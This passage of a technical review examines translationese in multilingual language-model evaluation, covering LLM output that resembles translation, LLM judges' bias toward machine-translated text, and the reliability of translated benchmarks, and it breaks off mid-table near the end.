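If models learn from translated text, their own writing may resemble it. Valentini and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, both released around the start of 2025. They gave each model the first sentence of a speech in the European Parliament and asked it to continue in the same style for about 2,000 tokens. They then ran the results through their translationese detectors, which they had trained only on human writing and human translations so the detectors could not simply have learned to recognise machine output.

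| Language | Gemini passages classified as translated | Llama passages classified as translated |
|---|---|---|
| German | 60.2% | 37.6% |
| Spanish | 56.6% | 34.7% |

The detectors made almost no mistakes on human text in these languages. They also flagged some of the models' English, which suggests that LLM writing can look translated for reasons unrelated to translation. To check, the team repeated the experiment using only speeches by confirmed native speakers. The English text then showed little or no translationese, but the detectors still flagged German text 18% to 26% more than English.

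In word choice, the strongest sign of original German was frequent use of *auch* ("also"), while *äußerst* ("extremely") was a sign of translation. Both models mostly avoided *äußerst*, but they used *auch* more like translators than like German speakers. Valentini and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences removes the oddities readers notice but does not change how often models use common words.

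Their annotators' judgements fit this idea, since a native speaker marked none of Gemini's German sentences as translated. But the annotator saw single sentences, whereas the detector had whole passages, and translationese is much harder to detect in short texts. The sample also had only 60 sentences per language, from several kinds of text, and the annotators belonged to the research team.

Some features of the design may have raised the scores. The opening sentences came from English speeches, so the German prompts apparently contained translated sentences for the models to imitate. Native speakers rewrote the instructions in German and Spanish to avoid such an influence, but that would not change the sentence to be continued. A model's quirks can also shift the result in either direction. Llama used the Spanish article *el* less than half as often as Gemini or human writers. The detector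 treats *el* as a sign of translation, so Llama's Spanish looked more original.

There are two possible explanations for the rest. The models may do part of their processing in a form close to English, even when they write German, or they may imitate the translations in their training data. The models produced less translationese in Greek and Pashto than in German or Spanish, which could have helped to decide between these explanations. Valentini and colleagues suggest that the models saw fewer translations into Greek and Pashto. But earlier research cited by Kunz found that machine translation makes up an especially large share of web text in less-resourced languages, which weighs against that suggestion.

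For Pashto, there is a simpler possibility. The "native" training text came from Pashto Wikipedia, where some articles may be translations from English. A detector trained on such translations would learn to classify some translationese as original. That may also partly explain why the Pashto detector was less accurate than those for the other languages.

### Judges that prefer machine-translated text

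Developers now use LLMs to grade answers that would take people too long to read. If a judge prefers translationese, it will reward models for writing that way. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, report such a preference. (This is not the Zhang of *PAWS*.)

They took 200 items in each of 30 languages from Belebele, a reading comprehension benchmark, and divided the languages equally into high-, medium- and low-resource groups. For each item, a judge chose between a human reference text and a version that the NLLB translation system had put through a round trip. The two versions differed in length by no more than 5%. Because LLM judges sometimes favour whichever answer comes first, each judge saw every pair in both orders. The measure of bias uses only the pairs on which it made the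 same choice both times:

severity = consistent choices of the machine version / all consistent choices

If a judge is consistent on 150 of 200 pairs and picks the machine version in 45 of those 150, severity is 45/150 = 0.3. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, severity was low in high-resource languages and much higher in low-resource ones.

Zhang and colleagues describe the references as human-authored, but most of them are translations. In *The Belebele Benchmark*, Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2023) explain that annotators wrote questions and answers in English for passages from English websites, and human translators then put everything into the other languages. The translators had to keep each question closely aligned with its passage, which Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge could increase translationese. Of the 30 languages in the judge study, only English has original references.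 Zhang and colleagues do allow for this in an appendix, where they call the references "human-authored or high-quality translated".

For the other 29 languages, the Belebele experiment compares a human translation with the same translation after two rounds of machine translation. It can show that judges tolerate traces of machine translation, or prefer them to traces of human translation, but not that judges prefer translated text to text written directly in Zulu or Khmer.

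The study's second dataset is better suited to that question because it uses answers from Aya, which volunteers wrote in their own languages. The next table gives severity as a percentage for both datasets in a harder version of the test, where the researchers also added factual or logical errors to the machine version. The judges come from the Qwen3 family of open models, released in 2025. The last column shows the team's remedy, DIBJudge.

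| References | Languages | Untuned judge | Ordinary fine-tuning | DIBJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | High-resource | 8.1 | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Belebele | Medium-resource | 9.1 | 8.5 | 1.3 |
| Belebele | Low-resource | 12.6 | 11.7 | 9.7 |
| Aya | High-resource | 9.1 | 10.3 | 4.3 |
| Aya | Medium-resource | 11.1 | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Aya | Low-resource | 27.2 | 26.6 | 16.4 |

Severity is again highest in low-resource languages, so that pattern doesn't depend on translated references. But it may not reflect a preference for machine translation. A judge that could not read Yoruba and chose at random would have a severity of about 50%, and the untuned judge's figure for Yoruba is 47.2%. The rise could mean only that the judge detects fewer errors in languages it handles less well. Only a value above 50% would show that a judge favours the machine version overall, and no language in these two datasets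 has one.

When both versions are correct, the ideal score is less clear. A judge with no preference would have a severity of 50%, while one that always chose the human reference would have a severity of zero. Zero is better only if the reference is better written. Asking native speakers to choose from the same pairs would settle whether it is.

### Two proposed causes and a remedy

Zhang and colleagues propose that judges mistake two other properties of a text for quality. If so, these properties would be spurious cues in this report's sense, with the judge's verdict in place of a label.

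The first is closeness to English inside the model. An LLM processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents it as vectors. The team measured how closely a text's vector at each layer, h(x), points in the same direction as the average vector for English, c, then compared the two versions:

alignment(x) = average over layers of cos(h(x), c)

CAD = alignment(reference) − alignment(machine version)

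A negative CAD means that the machine version is closer to English. The second property is predictability, measured by how surprising the model finds each of a text's T tokens when it has already seen an English translation:

surprisal(x) = −(1/T) Σ log P(token | English translation, earlier tokens)

SSR = surprisal(machine version) / surprisal(reference)

An SSR below 1 means that the machine version is more predictable than the reference. For example, if the average surprisal is 2 for the machine version and 2.5 for the reference, the SSR is 0.8. This is a plausible value for machine translation, which tends to replace rare words with common ones.

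In the main analysis, judges chose the machine version more often when CAD was low, and SSR tended to be lower where the machine version won. However, an appendix reports that the machine version wins more often as CAD rises, and describes CAD as a difference in structure between a translation and its source. The evidence for the first cause is therefore hard to interpret. The result for predictability is more consistent but is still a correlation. Predictable text may also be more fluent, which could give a judge a good reason to favour it.

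DIBJudge tries to keep both properties out of the verdict. It gives the judge one representation of the text for making decisions and uses a second during training to absorb the unwanted information. The second learns to detect closeness to English and predictability. Training then minimises

loss = judging errors + β × information kept + γ × errors in detecting the two properties + λ × overlap between the representations

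The second term, the "information bottleneck" of the title, compresses the first representation so that it keeps little beyond what is needed for the verdict. The last term penalises correlations between the two representations, which makes the judge less likely to use information from the second. The weights β, γ and λ set the relative strength of the terms.

Zhang and colleagues report that severity was lower than with ordinary fine-tuning by an average of 80% on Belebele, 56% on Aya and 75% on news summaries. They describe the improvement as strongest in low-resource languages. For altered answers on Belebele, however, the table above shows severity falling by about 84% in high- and medium-resource languages but by only 17% in low-resource ones, where the problem is worst.

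The method did not make the judges less accurate overall. On M-RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers in 23 languages, the larger DIBJudge scored 91.4%, compared with 88.6% for another judge built on the same Qwen3 model and trained on the same data. M-RewardBench is translated, but DIBJudge also led by 87.5% to 85.3% on MM-Eval, which relies more on native speakers' data. Answer length also affected its judgments less, although its training did not target length. The method is therefore a useful general remedy for superficial judging, but for the same reason its success is weak evidence that translationese was the original problem.

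### Answering directly or translating into English first

Translating a prompt into English before answering it is translate-test with an LLM in place of a fine-tuned classifier. Translating the instructions ("choose the best answer") is separate from translating the material they apply to, since a developer can write the instructions in English without translating the user's text.

English instructions usually seem to be good enough. In *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 translated journalism between Spanish and Chinese, with an average quality score of 8.33 for English or Spanish instructions and 8.20 for Chinese ones. Older and smaller models were more sensitive to the prompt's language. *How and Where to Translate?* (2025) covers Hindi and French. In it, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo, both from 2024, did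 worse when any part of the prompt was translated out of English, while models based on the older, more multilingual BLOOMZ mostly improved.

*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested LLM judges in languages including Spanish and Basque, and found English instructions sufficient and often preferable. Under English instructions, judges trained on fully translated data agreed less with the reference verdicts than judges trained on partly translated data. This may be partly because fully translated training data gives a judge less exposure to English instructions.

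Translating the question itself is riskier because an error can change what the model has to answer. *SoT* (2025) introduces a prompting method in which the model works through a question's content in another language, and compares it with versions that translate the question instead. The translating versions were less robust, whether the LLM or an external system translated the question, because translation errors carried over into later steps. This comparison does not show whether translating the question is worse than answering it directly.

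The origin of the test questions matters here too, because translating into English first returns questions originally written in English to their original language. Translating first lowered accuracy on *CulturALL*'s native prompts, which depend on local culture. Better results from translating first on a translated benchmark would therefore not justify doing so for such questions. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) also finds that translated benchmarks are a less reliable guide to local knowledge than to widely shared school subjects.

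Even with native questions, translating them first changes both the text the model receives and, usually, the language it reasons in. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) can separate these changes. It gives a model language-specific questions either in their original language or in Google's English translation, and separately instructs the model which language to think in. If a model reasons better in English but translation loses information, it should do best when it receives the original question and thinks in English.

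## Can scores on translated benchmarks be trusted?

A benchmark translated from English can make a model look worse or better in another language than it is. Scores are too low when a mistranslation makes the official answer wrong, or when translation removes word matches that the model relies on, as on XNLI. Scores are too high when the translated text stays so close to English that it is easier than text written by speakers of the language, or when it shares artifacts with the model's training data. Even a good translation also keeps the subject matter of the English benchmark.

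Errors, style and content are easy to confuse, because all of them can make a translated test differ from a native one.

| | Example | Effect on the score | Would a more accurate translation fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | An Icelandic test offers the bird *turkey* as an answer instead of the country | Usually lowers it | Yes |
| Style (translationese) | A premise has one word for "children" and its hypothesis another | Lowers or raises it | Not necessarily |
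| Content | A question about American history, asked in Estonian | Makes it a poor guide to knowledge of Estonia | No |

### Tests of machine translation

Some of the clearest evidence that translated test data can inflate a system's scores comes from machine translation. The annual competition run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) formerly used the same test sets for both directions of a language pair. In the Chinese-to-English tests, about half of the Chinese sentences came from Chinese news, and the rest were human translations of English news.

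In *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets*, Zhang and Toral (2019) split three years of results for 17 translation directions by whether the input was original text or a translation. Human judges had rated the output from 0 to 100. In every direction, the best system scored higher on translated input. For English into Turkish in 2017, it scored 40.0 on original English and 65.2 on translated English. For Russian into English in 2018, the difference was close to zero. The effect tended to be smaller in directions where systems translated well.

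Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, found an effect in the same direction for almost all competing systems. The average difference ranged from 1.65 to 18.04 points, depending on the translation direction. They also re-examined a 2018 claim that a Chinese–English system had matched human translators. On original Chinese, human translations scored 67.1 and the system's best version 64.8, but on Chinese translated from English, the system led by 73.8 to 70.0. Each half had only about 90 distinct sentences, so neither lead is secure.

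The two halves of these test sets contain different sentences, so one half might simply have easier topics. Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation*, removed most of that difference by having professionals translate sentences into another language and back, which gave an original and a translated version of each input. Human judges rated the systems' output higher for the translated version in all four directions tested. BLEU, an automatic score that counts word sequences shared with a human reference translation, rose by 6 to 11.5 points for systems with ordinary training. This rise is probably inflated, because translators had produced the translated version from the reference itself. The human ratings don't have this problem, because the judges compared the output with the input.

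Translated references can also mislead. When the input was originally written in the source language, the reference is a translation, and BLEU rewards a system for resembling it. Edunov and colleagues found that human judges preferred systems trained with additional native text in the output language, but BLEU showed no consistent advantage for these systems on such input. One of them ranked first in the human evaluation at WMT 2018 but sixth by BLEU.

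Translated text is easier in these tests, where a system translates it back into its original language and the translator has already replaced idioms with phrases that have a close equivalent in that language. But on XNLI, translating the premise and hypothesis separately seems to make the items harder.

### The same questions in two translations

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 recent "decision models" on human and LLM translations of the same items. These are language models fine-tuned to give a probability for each answer option. Each model answered 100 items from XNLI and 100 from Belebele, a reading comprehension test, in three versions: the English original, the benchmark's own human translation and an LLM translation.

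| Average accuracy of the 25 models | English | Human translation | LLM translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, 13 other languages | 98.8 | 94.1 | 97.7 |
| XNLI, 10 other languages | 91.2 | 81.2 | 87.1 |

The models scored higher on the LLM's version in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. Using that version reduced the gap with English from 4.7 points to 1.1 on Belebele and from 10.0 to 4.1 on XNLI, so more than half of the apparent language gap on these items depends on which translation is used. The effect varies greatly by language.

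| Language | Belebele, human | Belebele, LLM | XNLI, human | XNLI, LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 98.8 | 99.0 | 87.8 | 88.2 |
| Spanish | 98.4 | 98.9 | 86.4 | 86.8 |
| Swahili | 95.0 | 98.1 | 80.0 | 84.4 |
| Vietnamese | 93.8 | 98.6 | 76.8 | 86.2 |
| Hindi | 90.2 | 97.6 | 78.3 | 88.2 |
| Tamil | 83.5 | 92.6 | – | – |

Du and colleagues also report pooled results for 19 benchmarks. Relative to English, the models lost 4.1 points on human-translated items and only 0.6 on items the team translated with an LLM. This comparison is much weaker evidence because it mixes tasks and languages. Models lost the most on XNLI, which is largely human-translated. The LLM translations filled gaps in other benchmarks, including one on when to call a software tool, where models lost little. The pooled loss on items that benchmark makers had machine-translated was 5.3 points, larger than for human translations,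 but this comparison has the same weakness.

The content is identical in the paired comparison, so the difference in scores must come from translation errors or style. Du and colleagues suggest that the LLM's translations are easier because they stay close to the English, and conclude that LLM-translated test sets understate the gap between languages. That conclusion treats the human translations as the standard, but there are reasons to doubt their quality. When Agrawal and colleagues had XNLI relabelled, native speakers agreed with only about two-thirds of the Hindi labels. Hindi is also the language where the LLM's version of XNLI raised scores the most, by 9.9 points. If the LLM made fewer mistakes than the human translators, the higher scores on its version may be fairer.

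The models' confidence is a further hint that some labels may be wrong. On the human-translated version of XNLI in Vietnamese, their accuracy was 9.4 points lower than on the LLM-translated version, but their average confidence was only 3.6 points lower. Wrong labels would have this effect, since a model that interprets a sentence correctly would stay confident even if its answer didn't match the label. But a model can also be confident when it misinterprets a sentence.

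Style could matter too, because an LLM that receives a premise and hypothesis together can, unlike XNLI's translators, translate the same word the same way in both. The LLM's version did raise scores more on XNLI than on Belebele (5.9 points against 3.6), although Belebele scores had less room to rise. Asking native speakers to relabel both versions would show how much of the difference comes from errors. The study covers only two benchmarks and one LLM translator, and another translator might produce a smaller difference.

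Older machine translation could instead make a test harder. On XNLIeu, models scored lower on raw machine translations into Basque than on the post-edited versions. Whether a machine-translated test is too hard or too easy therefore depends on the system that translated it, so we can't tell which from the label "machine-translated" alone.

### What errors cost

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much translation errors lower scores. It covers three English tests translated by DeepL, a commercial system: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (maths problems). Some errors change the question. A Danish science question asks about a shorter stopping time instead of a shorter stopping distance. A Slovene maths problem turns feet into metres, which makes the calculation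 invalid. In a French question about whether an action is morally wrong, *wrong* is translated as *faux* ("false").

Four LLMs marked errors in the translations, and the team related them to the answers of eight other models. Their statistical model was:

P(correct in translation) = σ(β₁T + β₂S + β₃E + C)

T is 1 if the translation has a marked error, S is 1 if the English original has a flaw, and E is 1 if the model answered the English version correctly. C adjusts for the language, the test and the model, and σ converts the sum into a probability. Including E matters because a question might be hard both to translate and to answer.

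Accuracy was 6 to 8 percentage points lower when an LLM had marked a translation error, depending on which LLM did the marking. Among questions the model answered correctly in English, the drop was 6 to 11 points. GPT-5.2, whose markings agreed best with those of professional translators, marked an error in 63% of cases, and the drop estimated from its markings was 6.76 points. The total loss would then be about 0.63 × 6.76 = 4.3 points, which is as large as many of the reported benchmark gaps between languages.

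This estimate is a correlation, and T does not isolate plain errors. The LLMs also marked awkward or ungrammatical phrasing, so part of the effect could come from style. Even GPT-5.2 agreed only moderately with the professionals (an F1 of 0.55). If its mistakes were random, they would make the estimated drop too small.

Thellmann and colleagues also predicted each model's score with all translation errors removed, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. They conclude that errors penalize all the models roughly equally. But their formula uses the same error penalty, β₁, for all eight models, so it largely assumes this result. Letting the penalty differ between models would be a better test.

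Translation errors probably lower strong models' scores more than weak models' on multiple-choice tests. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025) points out that a model still picks an answer when the question has become incoherent, and that answer is little evidence of its understanding. WinoGrande questions have two options, so guessing is right half the time. Suppose translation makes 20% of the questions unreadable. A model that would otherwise score 90% drops to 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82%, while one that would otherwise score 60% drops to 58%. The order stays the same, but the lead shrinks from 30 points to 24, and a small lead could become indistinguishable from noise.

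Errors can be far more common in benchmarks for smaller languages. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues had three annotators check samples from Icelandic benchmarks.

| Icelandic benchmark | Translation | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | Human, adapted to Iceland | No severely flawed items |
| ARC, first version | Machine | 55% valid, 7% severely flawed |
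| ARC, second version | Machine | 20% valid, 37% severely flawed |
| MMLU | Machine | Under 10% valid |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | Machine | No valid items |

The two versions of ARC come from the same English test, so comparing them shows how much the choice of translation matters. However, the annotators put items with wrong answers and items with very poor translations in the same "severely flawed" category, and a model might still answer some of the poorly translated items correctly. The annotators also agreed rather poorly on MMLU and HellaSwag, and the MMLU sample had only 28 items.

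The turkey example comes from the Icelandic part of Belebele, which humans are supposed to have translated without machine translation. The question asks for a country and the correct option is Turkey, but the Icelandic text has *kalkúnn*, the bird. Ingimundarson and colleagues argue that no fluent translator would write this and suspect that the translators used machine translation, at least in places. If so, comparisons between "human" and machine translations, including the one by Du and colleagues, may partly compare one machine's output with another's.

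### Questions that nobody translated

Native benchmarks avoid translation errors and translationese because they are written in the language they test. *TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020) contains 204,000 question-answer pairs in 11 languages, including Bengali, Finnish and Swahili. Question writers saw the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked something they wanted to know that the excerpt didn't answer. The question could stray from the excerpt's topic. For example, "Apple is a fruit" might lead someone to ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. The team then searched Wikipedia in the same language for an article that might contain the answer, and annotators marked the answer if there was one.

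This method reduces word overlap with the answer and also changes what people ask about. One Bengali writer asked about the taste of sapodilla, a fruit that English texts seldom mention. Clark and colleagues argue that translated tests are more English-like in wording and content and may exaggerate how well models transfer from English.

A native test lacks the matched items that make scores comparable across languages. If a model scores lower in Bengali than in Finnish on TyDi QA, the Bengali questions may be harder, or Bengali Wikipedia may contain fewer answers. Writing questions directly in the target language doesn't guarantee quality either. An LLM wrote the questions in one Icelandic benchmark from Icelandic Wikipedia, and Ingimundarson and colleagues judged fewer than half of the sampled items valid. One question was which couple had a son named Sigurjón Nordal, a name that does not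 appear in the article.

Even a perfectly translated benchmark may not cover what speakers of the new language want to know. In *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), Lillepalu and Alumäe cite an analysis of MMLU that found 28% of its questions require culturally sensitive knowledge. Of the geography questions, 84.9% concern North America or Europe. Lillepalu and Alumäe's own benchmark includes 800 questions from an Estonian board game, such as which island usually hosts the Nargen Opera's concerts. A model could do well on a flawless Estonian translation of MMLU without knowing such facts. Its score would still fairly measure how well it answers MMLU's questions in Estonian, but it wouldn't show whether the model can answer the questions Estonians ask.

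### Do translated tests rank models correctly?

Someone choosing between models may care more about their order than their exact scores. *Gold vs. Translation* compared how 29 models ranked on DeepL translations of MMLU and on native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages. It used Kendall's τ to measure agreement between the rankings, where 1 means they are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated. A τ of 0.89 means the two tests put about 94% of model pairs in the same order, and a τ of 0.51 means about 75%.

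| Native test | Content | τ | Evidence that translated MMLU adds information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | University entrance and medical licensing exams | 0.89 | Robust |
| Exam-ET (Estonian) | School exams | 0.88 | Robust |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | Local exams | 0.87 | Robust |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian) | Culture, geography and current affairs | 0.85 | Robust |
| Danish citizenship test | Danish society | 0.82 | Marginal |
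| INCLUDE (Estonian) | Local exams | 0.72 | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | People and events in Sweden | 0.51 | None |

High agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the models range from under 2 billion parameters to more than 70 billion. Almost any sensible test would rank the largest above the smallest. The last column therefore reports a stricter check, based on the equation

native score = a + b₁ × log(model size) + b₂ × Belebele score + b₃ × translated MMLU score

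The researchers asked whether the final term improved predictions once they knew a model's size and its reading comprehension in the language. It helped most for Skolprov, where it explained a further 12.8% of the variation in scores. They found no significant improvement for SwedishFacts.

Scores on the translated test match scores on a native test best when the two tests have similar content. School physics is much the same in Sweden and the United States, but a translated American exam contains little about Swedish public figures. The result for the Norwegian quiz was robust despite its local content, perhaps because models that know more about the world in general also know more about Norway. The poor result for SwedishFacts may not be due to content alone, since it is the only test where models write their own answers instead of choosing from options.

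The study provides little evidence about translationese. Its comparisons change style, errors and content at the same time, and Belebele, the control for language ability, is itself a translated test. The study also covers only European languages and one translation system. A high τ shows only that the models are ranked in a similar order, so every score could still be several points too low.

Other researchers have compared benchmark scores with human judgments of the models' answers. According to Lillepalu and Alumäe, *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* found a correlation of 0.68 for native Chinese tests such as CMMLU, but only 0.47 to 0.49 for translated ones. They also cite a smaller difference for Korean, where the correlation with a human ranking of models was 0.94 for KMMLU, a native exam, and 0.86 for a translated MMLU.

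These results favour native tests but don't show why those tests do better. CMMLU contains different questions from MMLU, so it differs in content as well as in errors and style. Translating CMMLU into English and back into Chinese, then repeating the comparison, would help separate the effects of translation from those of content. A large drop in agreement with human preferences would point to translation as the cause, while a small drop would point to content. Human preferences are also an imperfect standard, since people may reward a pleasant style over a correct answer.

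### Translation quality as a guide

*Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) seems at first to suggest the opposite. Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues examined whether a model's skill at translating into a language predicts its performance on other tasks in that language. They tested 14 models on nine benchmarks and scored their translations with seven metrics. For Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, the median correlation between translation quality and benchmark scores was 0.91 with the best metric.

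This is compatible with the human-preference results, which compare several models in one language, whereas Issaka and colleagues compare one model's performance across languages. Suppose model A scores 80% in Spanish and 50% in Swahili, and model B scores 78% and 54%. Translation quality could predict that both models do worse in Swahili without showing that B is the better choice there.

The benchmarks themselves may also explain part of the high correlations. HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, two of the nine, are machine-translated. In a language that machines translate badly, a model is likely to produce poor translations, but the test questions are also likely to contain more errors, which would lower its score even if it understood the language well. Some of the correlation would then come from faulty questions. For Phi-4, the best metric had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.98 with HellaSwag scores,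 while the median across metrics was only 0.62 for INCLUDE, which uses native exam questions from 44 languages. INCLUDE's exams also differ in difficulty between languages, which could also explain the lower figure.

Belebele's passages come from FLORES-200, one of the datasets on which the team measured translation quality, so comparing Belebele with translation quality on FLORES-200 partly uses the same text twice. Translation quality measured with BLEU had a correlation with Belebele of 0.86 to 0.89 on FLORES-200 and a second translation dataset, NTREX, but only 0.69 on a third, WMT24++. The high correlation on NTREX suggests that the shared text is not the main reason for the correlation, while the lower correlation on WMT24++ may reflect that dataset's different texts and languages. Some of the WMT24++ correlations also use as few as three languages, too few to be meaningful.

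Issaka and colleagues recommend using translation quality as a first screen, followed by tests of specific tasks. This is reasonable, especially for the many languages that have no other benchmark. A model that translates poorly into a language will probably perform poorly on other tasks in that language, but it may translate well and still be unable to answer the questions local speakers will ask.

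## How can one detect the problem and reduce it?

A dataset can contain a spurious cue that a particular model doesn't use, so the data and the model need separate checks. Checking the data first makes sense because it takes little work and shows which cues to look for in the model.

### Checking the data

The first step is to record the origin of every text field. For an NLI pair, the premise and hypothesis need separate entries that give the original language, who or what translated the text, and whether the translator saw the other field. If these records are missing, a detector may recover some of the information. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* cites a 2025 study by Kong and Macken in which classifiers distinguished human from LLM translations almost perfectly. However, detectors are much less reliable on single sentences.

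Developers can count how often each label appears in translated and in original text. If 90% of the translated posts in a hate-speech dataset are hateful but only 20% of the original ones are, a classifier could do well by recognising translations. HaloGuard's early training data had this flaw.

Next, developers should compare word overlap, length and negation for each label before and after translation. The gap between labels matters more than the overall average. Suppose overlap falls from 70% to 50% among entailments and from 40% to 32% among other pairs. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 18, which makes overlap a weaker cue. If overlap had fallen by 10 points for every pair, the gap would be unchanged, but a model trained on the original text would still be fitted to higher overlap than the translations have.

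Some of the change may come from the language itself. Basque and Finnish often use word endings where English uses separate words, so sentences are shorter and exact matches are rarer even in original text. Counting matches between dictionary forms reduces this problem. One can also translate the text back into English and measure overlap there, although this adds the effects of a second translation.

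The third check is a single-field baseline, such as a hypothesis-only classifier, trained and tested once on the original data and once on the translated data. A score above chance in both versions suggests that a cue remains after translation, and a clearly higher score in the translated version suggests that translation has added one. These baselines can't detect word overlap, which depends on both fields, so they don't replace the previous check.

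### Checking the model

The simplest check on a trained model is to compare its predicted label shares with the true ones in each language. If a third of the Hindi pairs are entailments but the model labels only a quarter of them that way, it may be treating a lack of matching words as evidence against entailment, though mistranslations could produce the same shortage. To distinguish the two causes, developers can add irrelevant words to the hypothesis, as in Naik and colleagues' stress test, and see whether the model's answer changes. Correct shares don't rule out the problem, since wrong entailments can offset missed ones.

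Developers should then train the model on translations into several languages other than the target, choosing ones that both the translation system and the model handle well. If translated Finnish improves the model's score on translated Spanish almost as much as translated Spanish does, most of the improvement can't come from practice in Spanish. In the Basque experiments, translated Urdu did poorly on every test set, so a team that had tried only Urdu would have missed the benefit of matching translated training data to translated test data.

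The last check is to test the model on both native and translated data. The key quantity is the difference between the two gains:

gain difference = gain on translated test data − gain on native test data

Each gain is the model's score after training on translations minus its score after training on original English. Suppose translate-train raises a model's score from 70% to 76% on translated items and from 68% to 71% on native ones. The gains are 6 and 3 points, so the gain difference is 3. In the terms used earlier for translate-train, this is

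(practice + benefit of matching) − (practice − cost of mismatch) = benefit of matching + cost of mismatch

The benefit of practice in the language cancels out of the gain difference if it is equal on both tests. A positive gain difference means that the translated benchmark overstates how much translate-train helps with native text, but translate-train can still help. For mBERT in Basque, the gain difference was 4.3 points, and the model still gained 10.4 points on native items.

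### When the two test sets differ in other ways

The gain difference alone can't show that translation is responsible. If the translated test contains American government reports and the native one contains football news, training data about government will help more on the translated test even if style makes no difference. The tests may also differ in difficulty, and a model that already scores 95% on one has little room to improve there. The native writers may also have avoided familiar cues, as the Basque writers did with negation.

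A better comparison keeps the content fixed, as Artetxe and colleagues did by having their native Spanish items translated into English. Training XLM-R on translated data improved its results on the English translations by just under one point more than on the Spanish originals. The gap was 1.4 points when they compared the same originals with XNLI's Spanish translations, which have different content. Some of the larger gap may therefore reflect content, although the change of language could have affected the smaller one.

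To keep the language fixed as well, developers could machine-translate the native items into another language and back, then compare gains on the original and back-translated versions. Native speakers would need to check that the labels are still correct after translation. The comparison would estimate the effect of machine translation on those items, but human translation might have a different effect.

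### How many test items are enough?

Small native test sets give imprecise results. The standard error of an accuracy score, which measures how much it would typically vary between random samples of test items, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where *p* is the accuracy and *n* is the number of items. At 75% accuracy, the 621 items in the native Basque set give √(0.75 × 0.25 / 621) = 0.017, or about 1.7 points. The usual 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 3.4 points in either direction. Reducing the standard error to 0.7 points would take about 3,800 items.

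This formula is for a single model's score. Two models tested on the same items usually get many of the same ones right and wrong, and those items reveal nothing about which model is better. Only items that exactly one model gets right affect the difference. If these make up a share *d* of the test, and the models' accuracies differ by *g*, then

standard error of the difference = √((d − g²) / n)

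On the native Basque set, XLM-R large got 16 more items right under translate-train than under zero-shot transfer, a gain of 2.6 points. How convincing this gain is depends on the disagreement rate, the share of items that only one version got right. If that rate were 10%, or 62 items, with translate-train right on 39 and zero-shot on 23, the standard error would be 1.3 points and the gain would be about twice that. At 20%, the standard error would be 1.8 points and the same gain would be much less convincing. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate samples would give a standard error of 2.5 points, which is too large in both cases. Researchers should therefore publish each model's answers to individual items, or at least the disagreement rate.

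The gain difference is less certain than either gain because it combines the errors of both:

standard error of the gain difference = √(SE² on translated items + SE² on native items)

If the translated Basque set has 5,010 items, like XNLI's English test set, and the disagreement rate is again 10%, the gain on that set has a standard error of about 0.45 points. The native set's standard error is 1.3 points, so the standard error of the difference between the two gains is also about 1.3 points. For XLM-R large, the measured difference is 0.1 points, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −2.5 to +2.7. Adding translated items would hardly narrow that range, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the native set.

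These calculations account only for variation from the choice of test items. Results also vary between training runs, so each model should be trained several times. If several hypotheses share a premise, the items aren't fully independent and the true error is probably larger than calculated.

### Marking translated text

The remedy that changes the text least is to add a tag to training examples that marks them as translated. Native text has no tag at test time, so the model should treat it as original. Machine translation researchers developed this method. When Yu and colleagues tried it on native questions, it barely improved on ordinary translate-train overall. Exact match rose in five of the eight languages, by as much as 2.0 points in Swahili, and fell in Arabic, Indonesian and Russian.

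The effect may have been small because the tag carried little new information. In translate-train, the original text is English and the text in every other language is translated, so a model can't easily tell whether the tag means "translated" or "not English." At test time it then receives untagged Finnish, a combination that did not occur in training. Adding tagged round-trip English would help separate the two meanings, and adding even a little untagged native Finnish would help more.

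### Removing translationese from a model's vectors

In *Towards Debiasing Translation Artifacts*, Dutta Chowdhury, Jalota and colleagues (2022) removed translationese from embeddings, the vectors a model uses to represent words or sentences. They trained a linear classifier to separate translated from original sentences, which gives a direction in the vector space along which the two differ. They then removed that direction from every vector. For a direction *w* of length 1 and a sentence vector *h*, the operation is

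new h = h − (w · h)w

If *w* is (1, 0) and *h* is (3, 2), the new vector is (0, 2), and the first coordinate no longer carries any information. Another classifier may find a different direction that still works, so they repeated the process until no linear classifier could do better than guessing. The best detector's accuracy, initially between 79% and 86% depending on the languages, fell to 50%.

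To test the effect on NLI, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues used a tenth of the SNLI training data and translated each premise and hypothesis separately into German and back. These are the accuracies for models using sentence vectors.

| Training data | Tested on original text | Tested on round-trip text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.6 | – |
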